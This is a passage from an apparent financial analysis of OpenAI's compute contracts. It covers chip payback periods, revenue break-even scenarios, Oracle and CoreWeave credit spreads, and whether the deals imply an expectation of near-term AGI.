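| 4 years | $10.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $12.1 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 5 years | $8.8 billion | $1.5 billion | $10.3 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 6 years | $7.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $9.1 billion | $4.2 billion |

Electricity at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost another $0.7 billion a year. The owner would then break even if the chips earned this rent for about 3.8 years. If OpenAI paid for all five years, the payback period for the whole $50 billion, with interest, would be just under five years, and the owner would still have the building and the old chips at the end.

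Short chip lives would therefore hurt OpenAI before they hurt Oracle. If much better chips came out in 2029, OpenAI would have to keep paying for the old ones until its contract ended, unless the contract allows an exchange. Oracle would suffer once it had to find a customer for six- or seven-year-old hardware, or if OpenAI stopped paying.

The inputs seem reasonable but leave room for error:

- **Costs.** Epoch AI's estimates of $30 billion for hardware and $14 billion for everything else would lower the yearly total to $8.9 billion. Nvidia's highest figure, $60 billion per gigawatt, would raise it to $12.8 billion if the extra money all went on chips. Microsoft spent about two-thirds of its capital budget on short-lived equipment in the quarter to June 2026, close to the 70% assumed here.
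- **Interest.** Oracle sold bonds in February 2026 at rates between about 4.7% and 6.9%, but shareholders expect more than bondholders do. At 6%, the yearly total is $9.6 billion, and at 12% it is $11.7 billion. Interest therefore matters less than whether the chips last three years or five.
- **Units.** If Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts count only IT power and the $50 billion buys a gigawatt of total power, the yearly cost rises by about 30% to $13.4 billion, and the margin disappears.
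- **Rent.** Oracle forecast in 2025 that its cloud infrastructure revenue would rise from $18 billion to $144 billion in four years, so OpenAI's payments probably also grow as buildings open. A running gigawatt could then cost OpenAI more than the average. OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill, at about $12.8 billion per gigawatt, suggests that the average is not far off.

At Abilene's planned density of 400,000 chips in 1.2 gigawatts, Oracle's average rent comes to about $4.60 per chip per hour, roughly a third less than the B200's market rent in September. The owner would need about $3.80 an hour to cover capital and electricity over five years, assuming the chips were never idle. Electricity accounts for only about 24 cents of that, so an owner will keep an old chip running at a rent far too low to have justified buying it. This explains much of the dispute over chip lifetimes.

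CoreWeave's results show how thin an owner's margin can be. The company lost $626 million on revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after paying $640 million in net interest, according to Fortune (2026). That interest was about 25% of its revenue. In the example, the first year's interest on $50 billion would be 30% of the rent.

A delay costs the owner much more once the chips are on site. If a finished building waits a year for power and the chips haven't been ordered yet, the yearly cost after that rises only from $10.3 billion to $10.4 billion. If the chips are already installed and sit idle for that year, they lose one of their five useful years, and the yearly cost rises to $13.1 billion. That would use up nearly all the rent, even before the owner paid for electricity.

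### Replacing the chips and keeping the building

An owner who replaced the chips every five years would buy four sets over twenty years, for a total of $140 billion at today's prices, and install them in a $15 billion site. The site's exact life hardly affects the result. Microsoft extended the accounting life of its data centers from 15 years to 25 in July 2026, but repaying the $15 billion over 25 years instead of 15 would save only about $0.35 billion a year.

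A shortage of electricity can also make an owner replace chips that customers would still pay to use. Epoch AI's projections imply that the chips planned for Shackelford will do about 2.2 times as much computing per watt as those at Abilene. Suppose an owner earns $13.3 billion a year from a gigawatt of Abilene's chips and has no spare power.

- If the price of computing stayed the same, the newer chips would bring in about $28.9 billion. The extra $15.6 billion would easily cover their yearly cost of $8.8 billion, so the owner should replace the old ones.
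- If the price halved, the old chips would bring in $6.7 billion and the new ones $14.4 billion. The extra $7.8 billion would not cover the cost, so the owner should keep the old chips.

Strong demand can shorten the time a chip stays in use at a full data center, even while it keeps old chips valuable elsewhere. So high H100 rental prices do not prove that OpenAI's suppliers will keep the same chips for six years.

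Chips are also better evidence than buildings of what someone expects in the next few years. An empty site in this example costs $1.5 billion a year, about 15% of what it would cost with chips. A leader who expected AGI in 2040 might still secure the site in 2028, because its owners could refit it several times by 2040. But chips installed in 2028 would probably be obsolete by then, so buying them makes sense only if they can pay for themselves much sooner.

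### What OpenAI has to sell

As a tenant, OpenAI has little equipment to pay off. It has to cover its rent and other costs, then earn enough to repay the investors who funded its earlier losses.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Research and development alone took about $19 billion, more than its revenue. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for.

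OpenAI's forecasts assume that growth will resume. In the July presentation, the company raised its revenue forecast for 2030 from just over $280 billion to $350 billion, compared with $36 billion in 2026. It expected to burn $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030, down from the forecast of about $305 billion it made in May. Stan notes that spending can rise while cash burn falls because partners finance much of the construction.

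鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, gives total forecast revenue for 2026–2030 as about $840 billion. That is slightly less than the $856 billion planned for compute and infrastructure alone. The forecasts also imply how much OpenAI expects to spend on everything else:

$840 billion − $856 billion − other costs = −$278 billion

Other costs ≈ $262 billion, or 31% of revenue

Sales and marketing alone took about 46% of revenue in 2025, so OpenAI must expect these costs to grow much more slowly than sales. The true share could be higher than 31% if suppliers are financing part of the $856 billion. Taking 31% as given, OpenAI has 69 cents of each dollar of revenue left for computing. It breaks even when:

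revenue = compute bill ÷ 0.69

This table applies the formula to three possible compute bills. The growth rates are calculated from $50 billion at the end of November 2026 to the middle of the year shown.

| Compute bill | Revenue needed | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| $184 billion in 2031, Bernstein's peak for the disclosed deals | $267 billion | 44% |
| $292 billion in 2030, if spending rises evenly from $50 billion in 2026 to a total of $856 billion | $425 billion | 82% |
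| $400 billion in 2031, for 30 GW at Oracle's average rent | $581 billion | 71% |

OpenAI would still lose money in 2030 on $350 billion of revenue if its spending rose evenly. The full 30 gigawatts at Oracle's price would cost more than that revenue, though OpenAI has not firmly committed to all 30.

### Slower growth and a lost year

The disclosed deals are the best test, because they contain most of what OpenAI has to pay for. With other costs at 31% of revenue, slower growth would have these effects:

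| Revenue growth per year | Revenue in 2031 | Surplus or shortfall in 2031 | Annualized revenue passes $267 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $115 billion | −$105 billion | Early 2036 |
| 30% | $166 billion | −$70 billion | Spring 2033 |
| 50% | $320 billion | $36 billion | Early 2031 |
| 70% | $568 billion | $207 billion | Early 2030 |

If sales stayed flat for a year, until November 2027, and then grew by 50% a year, the $36 billion surplus in 2031 would become a $37 billion shortfall. Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, especially since OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. But they show that OpenAI can't count on steady growth of 50% a year.

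Construction delays are less dangerous to OpenAI than slow growth in demand. At sites such as the Ohio campus, a construction delay postpones both OpenAI's rent and its sales. If the computers arrive on time but demand is late, OpenAI has to pay for idle capacity, find other users for it or raise more money. Bao reports that at its current rate of spending, OpenAI could use up the $122 billion it raised in March as early as 2028.

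After breaking even, OpenAI would still have to recover the $278 billion. If it reached $350 billion of revenue in 2030, then grew by 20% a year and kept 15% of its revenue as surplus cash, it would recover the money in 2034. If revenue stayed at $350 billion, recovery would take until early 2036. The growth rate and the 15% margin are assumptions, and investors would want a return as well as repayment.

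### Whether payback depends on AGI

OpenAI could pay for its disclosed contracts without AGI, but its sales would have to grow exceptionally fast, reaching $267 billion a year by 2031. That is equivalent to a billion people paying about $22 a month. Microsoft's revenue was $331 billion in the year to June 2026, so a software company can reach this size without AGI.

The computers could support sales on this scale. Renting roughly 14 gigawatts would cost $184 billion, so $267 billion of revenue would come to about $19 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's $50 billion at the end of November, spread over an estimated 3.5–6 gigawatts, came to $8–14 billion per gigawatt. Revenue per gigawatt would have to rise to between 1.4 and 2.3 times that level, and newer chips should roughly double the computing per watt. OpenAI might therefore need to earn little or no more from each unit of computing. It would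 mainly need enough customers to use much more computing at close to today's prices.

That may be hard. OpenAI has already cut prices to compete with Anthropic and cheap open-weight models, as 鲍 reports. If prices keep falling faster than OpenAI's costs, it will need far more usage, or models good enough that customers will pay extra. Models that can reliably do more office and programming work might be enough, even if they don't meet the charter's definition of AGI.

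AGI would make the revenue more plausible, but it would not guarantee payback, since rivals with similar systems could force down prices. Chips that start running in 2027 or 2028 also have to earn back most of their cost by about 2033, so AGI in 2035 would come too late to pay for them.

An OpenAI leader who thought only AGI could produce $267 billion of revenue would therefore need to expect AGI by about 2031, or be willing to gamble with investors' and suppliers' money. A leader who expected sales to keep growing by 45–50% a year could sign the same contracts with no view on AGI. In October 2025, when OpenAI had signed most of them, that forecast would have looked cautious. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from roughly $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025.

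## Reading the risk that credit and stock markets see in OpenAI's obligations

OpenAI can pay for its computing only if its sales grow very fast or investors keep giving it money. Markets price that risk every day, but mostly through other companies, because OpenAI has no listed shares and had no debt at the end of March 2026. Its capital spending that quarter was just $46 million, as Dina reports, because other companies borrow to build its data centers. Investors who want to bet on whether OpenAI will pay therefore trade the shares and debt of Oracle, CoreWeave and SoftBank, while lenders to individual projects set their own terms.

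### From a swap price to a chance of default

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower failing to pay. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Traders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Suppose the spread is 1.5% a year (150 basis points) and lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default. Insuring $10 million of debt then costs $150,000 a year, and the seller would have to pay $6 million if the borrower defaulted. The two sides come out even if the yearly chance of default is:

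1.5% ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 2.5%

Over five years, the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%.

This calculation probably overstates the chance of default that investors expect, because sellers also want a profit for taking the risk. The calculation also assumes a conventional recovery rate. If lenders would recover only 20%, the same spread would imply a 1.9% yearly chance of default.

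### Oracle's shares, rating and swaps

Investors at first welcomed OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle, whose shares rose more than 42% in a day in September 2025. The rating agency Moody's was more cautious. According to Cyprus Mail (2025), it had already given Oracle a negative outlook in July and now repeated its warning about "counterparty risk", the danger that the other side of a contract will not pay. Reuters' *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts* (2025) notes that Moody's did not change Oracle's rating.

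Oracle's swaps soon became a common gauge of worry about AI spending. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management said in October 2025 that she looked at them every morning (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*). In February 2026, Bank of America argued that Oracle's latest funding plan had dealt with the main risk, but other investors were unconvinced.

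Investors grew more pessimistic in June 2026, when Oracle reported negative free cash flow and about $260 billion of data center leases. Its shares had halved by early August, according to Ranganathan's *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. On July 20 they traded at about $123 after hitting their lowest level since April 2025 (TradingKey's *Oracle Shares Fall 4% to One-Year Low*). Oracle was therefore worth less than before investors learned of the OpenAI contract.

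S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, on July 9. Moody's and Fitch still rated it one notch higher in August. OpenAI was central to S&P's decision because it accounts for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion order backlog. According to PPC Land, S&P warned that if OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle might be unable to leave its data center leases, or might have to find new tenants on worse terms. Oracle also needs less computing for its own business than Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so it could use less of any capacity OpenAI left empty.

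Oracle rents data centers for 15 to 19 years, but the customer contracts that are supposed to cover the rent last at most five. If the $260 billion of leases averaged 17 years at level rents, Oracle would still owe about $184 billion after the first five years. Not all of these leases are for OpenAI, but Oracle needs demand for AI computing to last well beyond 2031 whoever the customer is.

S&P expects Oracle's debt to peak at 4.4 times yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, and could cut the rating again if the ratio stays above 4.5. With the same debt, earnings about 2% below the forecast would raise the ratio to 4.5. S&P still gave the new rating a stable outlook because it expects Oracle's cash flow to turn positive by 2029.

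The cost of insuring Oracle's debt has nearly doubled since March. This table applies the earlier formula, with 40% recovery, to spreads reported during 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Five-year spread | Implied chance of default over five years |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 | 1.98% | 15% |
| July 17 | 1.98% | 15% |
| Early August | 2.15% | 17% |
| November 25 | 3.56% | 26% |
| December 4 | 3.85% | 28% |

The March and July figures come from 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, the August figure from Ranganathan, and the November figure from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* gives the latest figure and a record yield of 8.47% on Oracle's 2031 bonds. If, as a made-up example, a third of the December spread were the sellers' profit for taking risk, the implied chance of default would be about 20% instead of 28%.

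In late November, Oracle tried to reassure investors by announcing that it had secured all the funding for its current round of investment. It had just sold $10 billion of shares and borrowed $10 billion at 7% to 8.5%, which completed its plan to raise $40 billion in the fiscal year. Oracle denied reports that it still needed money for the OpenAI contract, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Oracle's backlog had also grown by $26 billion in a quarter, mostly through contracts where customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware.

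The spread kept rising anyway. Secured funding makes it more likely that Oracle can finish the data centers, but OpenAI still has to pay for them afterward. On December 4, after reports that OpenAI had missed its revenue goal, the spread widened another 0.21 percentage points and Oracle's shares fell 7.8%.

### CoreWeave's bonds in October

CoreWeave's debt fell much further. Bonds it had issued in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026)). A bond's yield rises when its price falls, and a six-year bond with those terms would have to drop to about 80 cents on the dollar to yield 15%.

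The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached about 12% a year, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). If creditors recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, that price implies a 20% chance of default each year and 67% over five years. Some of the price is surely compensation for bearing risk, but investors plainly doubted that CoreWeave would repay everything on time.

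CoreWeave is a poorer gauge of OpenAI than Oracle. 鲍 and 张 report that CoreWeave's backlog was about $104 billion at the end of June. Its known contracts with OpenAI total at most $22.4 billion, so on the public figures OpenAI accounts for up to about a fifth of the backlog, compared with half of Oracle's. CoreWeave also used up $5.7 billion of cash in the second quarter and depends on new borrowing, so it could get into trouble even if OpenAI paid every bill.

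Higher yields don't raise the interest on fixed-rate debt that a company already has, but they make the next data center more expensive. For an owner spending $50 billion on one gigawatt, with chips that last five years, equal yearly payments would be:

| Interest rate | Yearly payments | Left from $13.3 billion of rent after $0.7 billion of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5%, the top of Oracle's November range | $10.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
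| 15%, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds | $12.8 billion | −$0.2 billion |

Before staff costs, the project makes money at Oracle's average rent if it is financed at 8.5%, and loses money if it is financed at 15%. Companies also use customers' prepayments and cheaper loans secured on the chips, so they don't finance whole sites at their highest bond yield. But if investors kept asking for 15%, specialized cloud companies would have to charge OpenAI more or build less.

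### SoftBank and the lenders to individual projects

SoftBank depends on OpenAI as a shareholder and, through SB Energy, as landlord of the Ohio campus. It expected to own about $65 billion of OpenAI by October 2026. When Bloomberg reported in June that OpenAI might delay its stock market listing until 2027, SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

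SoftBank also reportedly had to cut a loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders found the private company hard to value, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. Lenders can check the price of listed shares every day and sell them if the borrower defaults. They can't easily do either with OpenAI's shares, so the smaller loan may reflect the lack of a market price as much as doubts about OpenAI's prospects.

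SB Energy published its prospectus on September 2 and revised it on September 21, but by late October it was considering delaying its listing until December or 2027. Investors were unenthusiastic about the valuation it sought, about $60 billion, despite its $430 billion of future contracts (金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026)). Nvidia's backstop covers only finished phases, so a buyer of SB Energy's shares would also bear the risk that the company fails to finish a phase.

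The timing also hurt SB Energy. CoreWeave's bonds had just slumped, and Firmus, an Australian data center company backed by Nvidia, had withdrawn its own listing, so investors' reluctance extended beyond the Ohio project.

Oracle's financial troubles can affect OpenAI's data centers through some of the loans that fund them. Ranganathan reports that the terms of $14 billion of debt for a Michigan campus depend on Oracle's credit rating. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Oracle's spending and debt had led Blue Owl to back out of funding a $10 billion Oracle data center meant for OpenAI. Blue Owl denied that Oracle's debt was the reason.

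Utilities also want protection in case a large customer can't pay for the power plants and lines built for it. In Wisconsin, where a Stargate site is under construction, Oracle sued the state's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators. S&P cut Oracle's rating weeks later, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service.

### OpenAI's own fundraising

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion and confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June. Altman reportedly refused to list early at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast, and that the money raised in March gave it flexibility (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

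By early December, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target, according to Financial Times reporting that Landymore cites. That $20 billion would cover less than five months of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

This is the most direct market evidence about OpenAI, since these investors would own part of the company itself. But it doesn't show that they expect OpenAI to fail. They may only want a lower price than Altman will accept, or prefer to wait for the fuller accounts that a listing would bring.

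Anthropic had no such trouble, raising $81 billion in November in the largest stock market listing ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's flat sales and large losses therefore explain its difficulty better than a general loss of faith in AI, which would have hurt Anthropic too.

### The autumn sell-off in proportion

CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6% in one week in October, as 정 reports, and some of its bonds traded at prices typical of companies close to default. The rest of the market moved much less. An index of semiconductor shares was down 7.5% for the month as of October 14. The average yield on junk bonds (those rated below investment grade) was 8.41%, an 18-month high but little more than half of CoreWeave's yield (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026)).

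Investors had also changed their minds quickly. In April, CoreWeave had found enough buyers to enlarge a bond sale, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff in October that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally". He had an obvious reason to think so, but a price that moves this far in a few months is a weak basis for a forecast about 2031.

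Lenders charged AI companies more but kept lending to them. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters that "there is still a price" for projects further from completion. Oracle raised $20 billion of new money in November, which supports his view.

The spread on Oracle's swaps was wider in December than in CoreWeave's worst week in October, so it is harder to dismiss as a brief panic. At 3.85%, it is also far above the roughly 0.8% that Ranganathan gives for Oracle's large rivals in August. Even the 28% figure means that Oracle is more likely than not to pay all its debts over the next five years.

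### How much of the spread is about OpenAI

Oracle would be a risky borrower even with a safer customer. It had $129.5 billion of debt in May. By Oracle's reported numbers, that was about 4.3 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, although S&P's own estimate of the ratio was 3.6. The ratios for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all below 1. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the chance that Oracle defaults within five years if OpenAI pays, and *b* the chance if OpenAI doesn't:

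chance that OpenAI doesn't pay = (28% − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

If *a* is 15% and *b* is 50%, there is a 37% chance that OpenAI doesn't pay. If Oracle's own debts raise *a* to 25%, that chance drops to 12%. All these values of *a* and *b* are invented, and nobody can observe the real ones, so Oracle's spread can't be converted into a probability for OpenAI.

Several other things widen spreads or raise yields:

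- **Interest rates.** On the day CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%, high inflation figures briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30% (Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). That raises every company's borrowing costs. It can explain only a small part of CoreWeave's increase, though, since the average junk bond yielded so much less.
- **Construction delays.** Oracle's credit risk reached an earlier record in late September, and one of its bonds yielded over 8% (Nix (2026), in *Oracle-Aktie*). That was the month Oracle warned of possible power delays in New Mexico. A late site earns no rent even if OpenAI is willing and able to pay.
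- **The amount of borrowing.** S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) expects negative free cash flow across the six largest cloud and AI infrastructure companies in 2026 and 2027. They will need to sell more debt, and buyers may want higher yields to absorb it.
- **Forced selling.** Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in the main US investment-grade index, more than any other company outside finance. Many funds would have to sell them if Oracle lost its investment-grade rating. Investors may want protection against that drop in price even if they expect Oracle to repay its debts.

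The cost of insuring SpaceX's debt also hit a record in late November (Duprey 2026, *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*). SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic and Alphabet, so trouble at OpenAI alone can't explain the rise in AI companies' spreads. Changes in spreads on days with OpenAI news, such as December 4, are better evidence of the risk markets see in OpenAI than the level of spreads is, although other AI news can move prices on the same day.

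### Why doubts about payment are not doubts about AGI

A five-year swap bought in December 2026 covers defaults until about the end of 2031, so its price depends on how likely the borrower is to default by then. An investor who was certain that AGI would arrive in 2033 could still expect OpenAI to run out of money in 2029, and would then have good reason to insure Oracle's debt.

AGI could also arrive on time but profit a company other than OpenAI. If Anthropic built it first, for example, OpenAI might still be unable to pay its rent. Something similar happened on a small scale in July, when Oracle's spread rose to a record on the day investors were worrying that Kimi K3, a new AI model, would threaten OpenAI's products, according to 赵. Better AI from a competitor apparently made Oracle's debt look riskier.

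Bond prices are especially poor evidence of hopes for AGI because a lender earns the same interest however rich the borrower becomes. Brad Briner, North Carolina's treasurer, complained about Oracle that "we get the downside risks but don't get as much upside." Suppose a lender sees a 60% chance that AGI makes OpenAI immensely profitable and a 30% chance that OpenAI can't pay. The lender will charge for the 30% risk and gain nothing extra from the 60% chance. Shareholders share in the gains, so Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is better evidence of what investors expect from AI than Oracle's swaps are, though it doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive.

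Market prices in late 2026 also can't show what OpenAI's leaders believed when they signed most of their contracts a year earlier. The market's reaction at the time is more relevant. Investors who cared about Oracle's profits, and didn't need to believe in AGI, raised its value by more than 40% in a day when they learned how much it had sold. If so many investors thought the business was worth having, OpenAI's leaders could have thought so too while expecting only fast growth, not AGI. That pushes the likelihood ratio for the Oracle contract toward 1.

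A contract of the same size signed now would be stronger evidence that OpenAI's leaders expect more than ordinary growth, because they would have more reason to wait if they didn't. Suppliers now pay more to borrow and will probably try to pass the cost on, and OpenAI is bringing in less money than it planned.

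## Testing other explanations: securing supply, raising money and ordinary demand

OpenAI's leaders could have wanted most of these contracts without expecting AGI soon. Chips and power were scarce, the company needed other people's money, and it had more users than it could easily serve. These reasons don't rule out a belief in near AGI, because someone who held it would also want chips, money and customers. The likelihood ratio depends on whether these reasons alone would have led OpenAI to sign the contracts, so it helps to look for things that these explanations predict and a belief in near AGI doesn't.

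### Ordering before rivals can

If suppliers can meet only about 70% of demand, as Nvidia's Huang said, a company that orders late may get nothing. Early orders also keep scarce parts away from competitors. So a company that simply expected to need more computing in 2029 would have good reason to order in 2025, and would want cheap reservations from as many suppliers as possible. A leader who expected AGI by 2028 would care more about getting the computers quickly.

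OpenAI's memory agreements fit the supply explanation well. On October 1, 2025, after Altman met South Korea's president in Seoul, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory chips for Stargate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). The companies said OpenAI's demand could reach 900,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that chips are cut from). Tom's Hardware put that at around 40% of the world's output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

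In its statement, as Capital Brief reported it, OpenAI described 900,000 wafers as a target for the two manufacturers as they scaled up production. This doesn't establish that OpenAI had bought 40% of the world's memory. If the manufacturers build new factories to reach the target, other buyers will lose less supply.

The money also suggests a smaller purchase. IEEE ComSoc gives an estimate of more than $71.3 billion over four years, or about $17.8 billion a year. At 900,000 wafers a month, that would be roughly $1,650 per wafer:

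$17.8 billion ÷ 10.8 million wafers ≈ $1,650

At that price, the world's entire DRAM output would sell for about $41 billion a year, well below what memory makers earned from DRAM in 2024. So the estimate is probably based on far fewer wafers, or on a slow rise to the full number. Like the Nvidia letter of intent, the memory agreements gave OpenAI a place in the queue for supply and, as far as is known, cost it little.

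Memory was expensive a year later, when Altman complained that suppliers were not expanding fast enough. OpenAI's plans may have contributed to the high prices, but a letter of intent does not reduce the supply of chips, and every other AI company was buying memory too.

Anthropic's accounts are better evidence of what it costs to order compute late. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was spending somewhat less on compute than some competitors. In the third quarter it had to pay for $5 billion of short-term capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that the share of revenue left after paying for compute fell from 52% to 42%, partly because short-term capacity costs more. A 42% margin on revenue of $16.96 billion implies a compute bill of about $9.8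 billion, about half of it for short-term deals.

This supports the supply explanation, since a company that hadn't reserved enough computing had to pay more. But OpenAI's early orders did little to shut out its closest rival. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still grew by 47%, and it found suppliers for all that extra computing. Anthropic is more worried about the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build AI. It warned in its prospectus that they might "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

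Scarcity can explain why OpenAI ordered early, but not why it wanted 30 gigawatts. A company gains nothing by hoarding $300 billion of Oracle's computing unless it expects to use or resell it. The early orders must therefore rest on a forecast of how the computers will be used, which could involve AGI or just more customers. A leader who thought the first company to build AGI would win everything would also have an especially strong reason to keep chips from rivals.

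### Announcements that help to raise money

OpenAI's revenue was about $12–13 billion a year when it announced most of its deals. The analyst Gil Luria told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*). A company in that position needs suppliers and investors to cover the cost, and a very large announcement can help persuade them. Oracle's market value jumped by $244 billion on news of its contract, and AMD's by $63 billion. Either company could then raise money more cheaply by selling shares.

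Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which came to $10 billion for each gigawatt that OpenAI installed. OpenAI could spend that money on Nvidia's chips, adding to Nvidia's revenue. Some analysts call this "circular revenue", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment*.

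But this circular financing would pay for only part of the hardware. Each gigawatt needs about $35 billion of chips. Nvidia's $10 billion per gigawatt would cover 29% of that, and OpenAI would have to get the other $25 billion from customers, lenders or other investors. In effect, Nvidia would accept OpenAI shares as part of the price. Nvidia's later investment of $30 billion would cover an even smaller share if OpenAI bought all 10 gigawatts.

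AMD's warrant works in a similar way. The Korean analyst Jukan Lee argued that OpenAI could sell the AMD shares it earns and buy more AMD chips with the money. The full warrant covers about a tenth of AMD, so the $63 billion jump in AMD's market value would have been worth around $6 billion to OpenAI if it had already earned every share. That gives OpenAI a real incentive to announce a big deal, although it has to buy the chips before it can earn the shares.

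The arrangement with Microsoft is older and larger. Close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Spreading commitments across many companies also makes OpenAI's failure expensive for others, which gives them a reason to rescue it. In November 2025, many people suspected OpenAI of planning this. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government for financing, and spoke of a government "backstop". She wrote soon afterward that OpenAI was not seeking one and that using the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. Altman then denied wanting government guarantees for OpenAI's data centers, although he said the company had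 discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

A guarantee would have been valuable whatever OpenAI's leaders thought about AGI. For a one-gigawatt site that costs $50 billion, borrowing at 6% instead of 8% saves about $0.7 billion a year, or about $21 billion a year across 30 gigawatts. But Friar spoke after OpenAI had announced nearly all of its 2025 deals, and her remark doesn't show that the company signed them to become too big to fail. From the outside, a company with that plan would look much like one that bought from every supplier it could find.

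The fundraising explanation fits the headline totals better than it fits the contracts. OpenAI left the $300 billion price out of its Oracle announcement, whereas a company that mainly wanted to impress investors would have advertised its largest purchase. OpenAI also signed the Ohio lease in August 2026, after Oracle's shares had halved and investors had become wary of its obligations.

By contrast, this explanation does predict the smaller total that OpenAI gave worried investors in February 2026 while its contracts stayed in place.

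### Whether OpenAI is short of computers for its customers

OpenAI has complained for two years that it is short of computing power, citing delayed features and limits on use. 鲍 and 张 report that an unnamed person told the New York Times in September 2026 that the company still felt very short. If OpenAI can't serve the people who already want its products, it has an obvious reason, unrelated to AGI, to buy more computers.

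The shortage is real, but it is weaker evidence of demand from paying customers than it seems. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying in late 2025. People will use far more of a free product than they would buy, so OpenAI could be short of computers for its free users without having customers whose payments would cover the rent on more.

The size of the shortage also depends on how OpenAI divides its compute between research and customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research. Moving a tenth of the total from research to customers would have increased the capacity for serving them by about a fifth. OpenAI chose to limit its users and keep that compute for research, which suggests that its leaders value better future models highly. They may expect AGI, or they may expect to lose customers soon if their models become outdated.

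Recent prices don't fit the complaint about a compute shortage very well. A company with more paying customers than it can serve would normally raise prices, but OpenAI cut them to compete with Anthropic and cheap open-weight models. Its annualized revenue was also flat in October and November 2026. The company may have been short of computing power for research and free users while competing hard for paying customers.

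The best evidence of unmet demand comes from outside OpenAI. H100 rental prices rose by 22% in one month in late summer 2026. Anthropic introduced usage limits that frustrated many customers, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use. Customers were willing to pay for more AI than companies could supply, though not always to buy it from OpenAI.

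Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was skeptical that AGI was close, but Microsoft still took the site next to Abilene after OpenAI gave it up. So at least one company wanted the capacity even though its leader didn't expect AGI soon.

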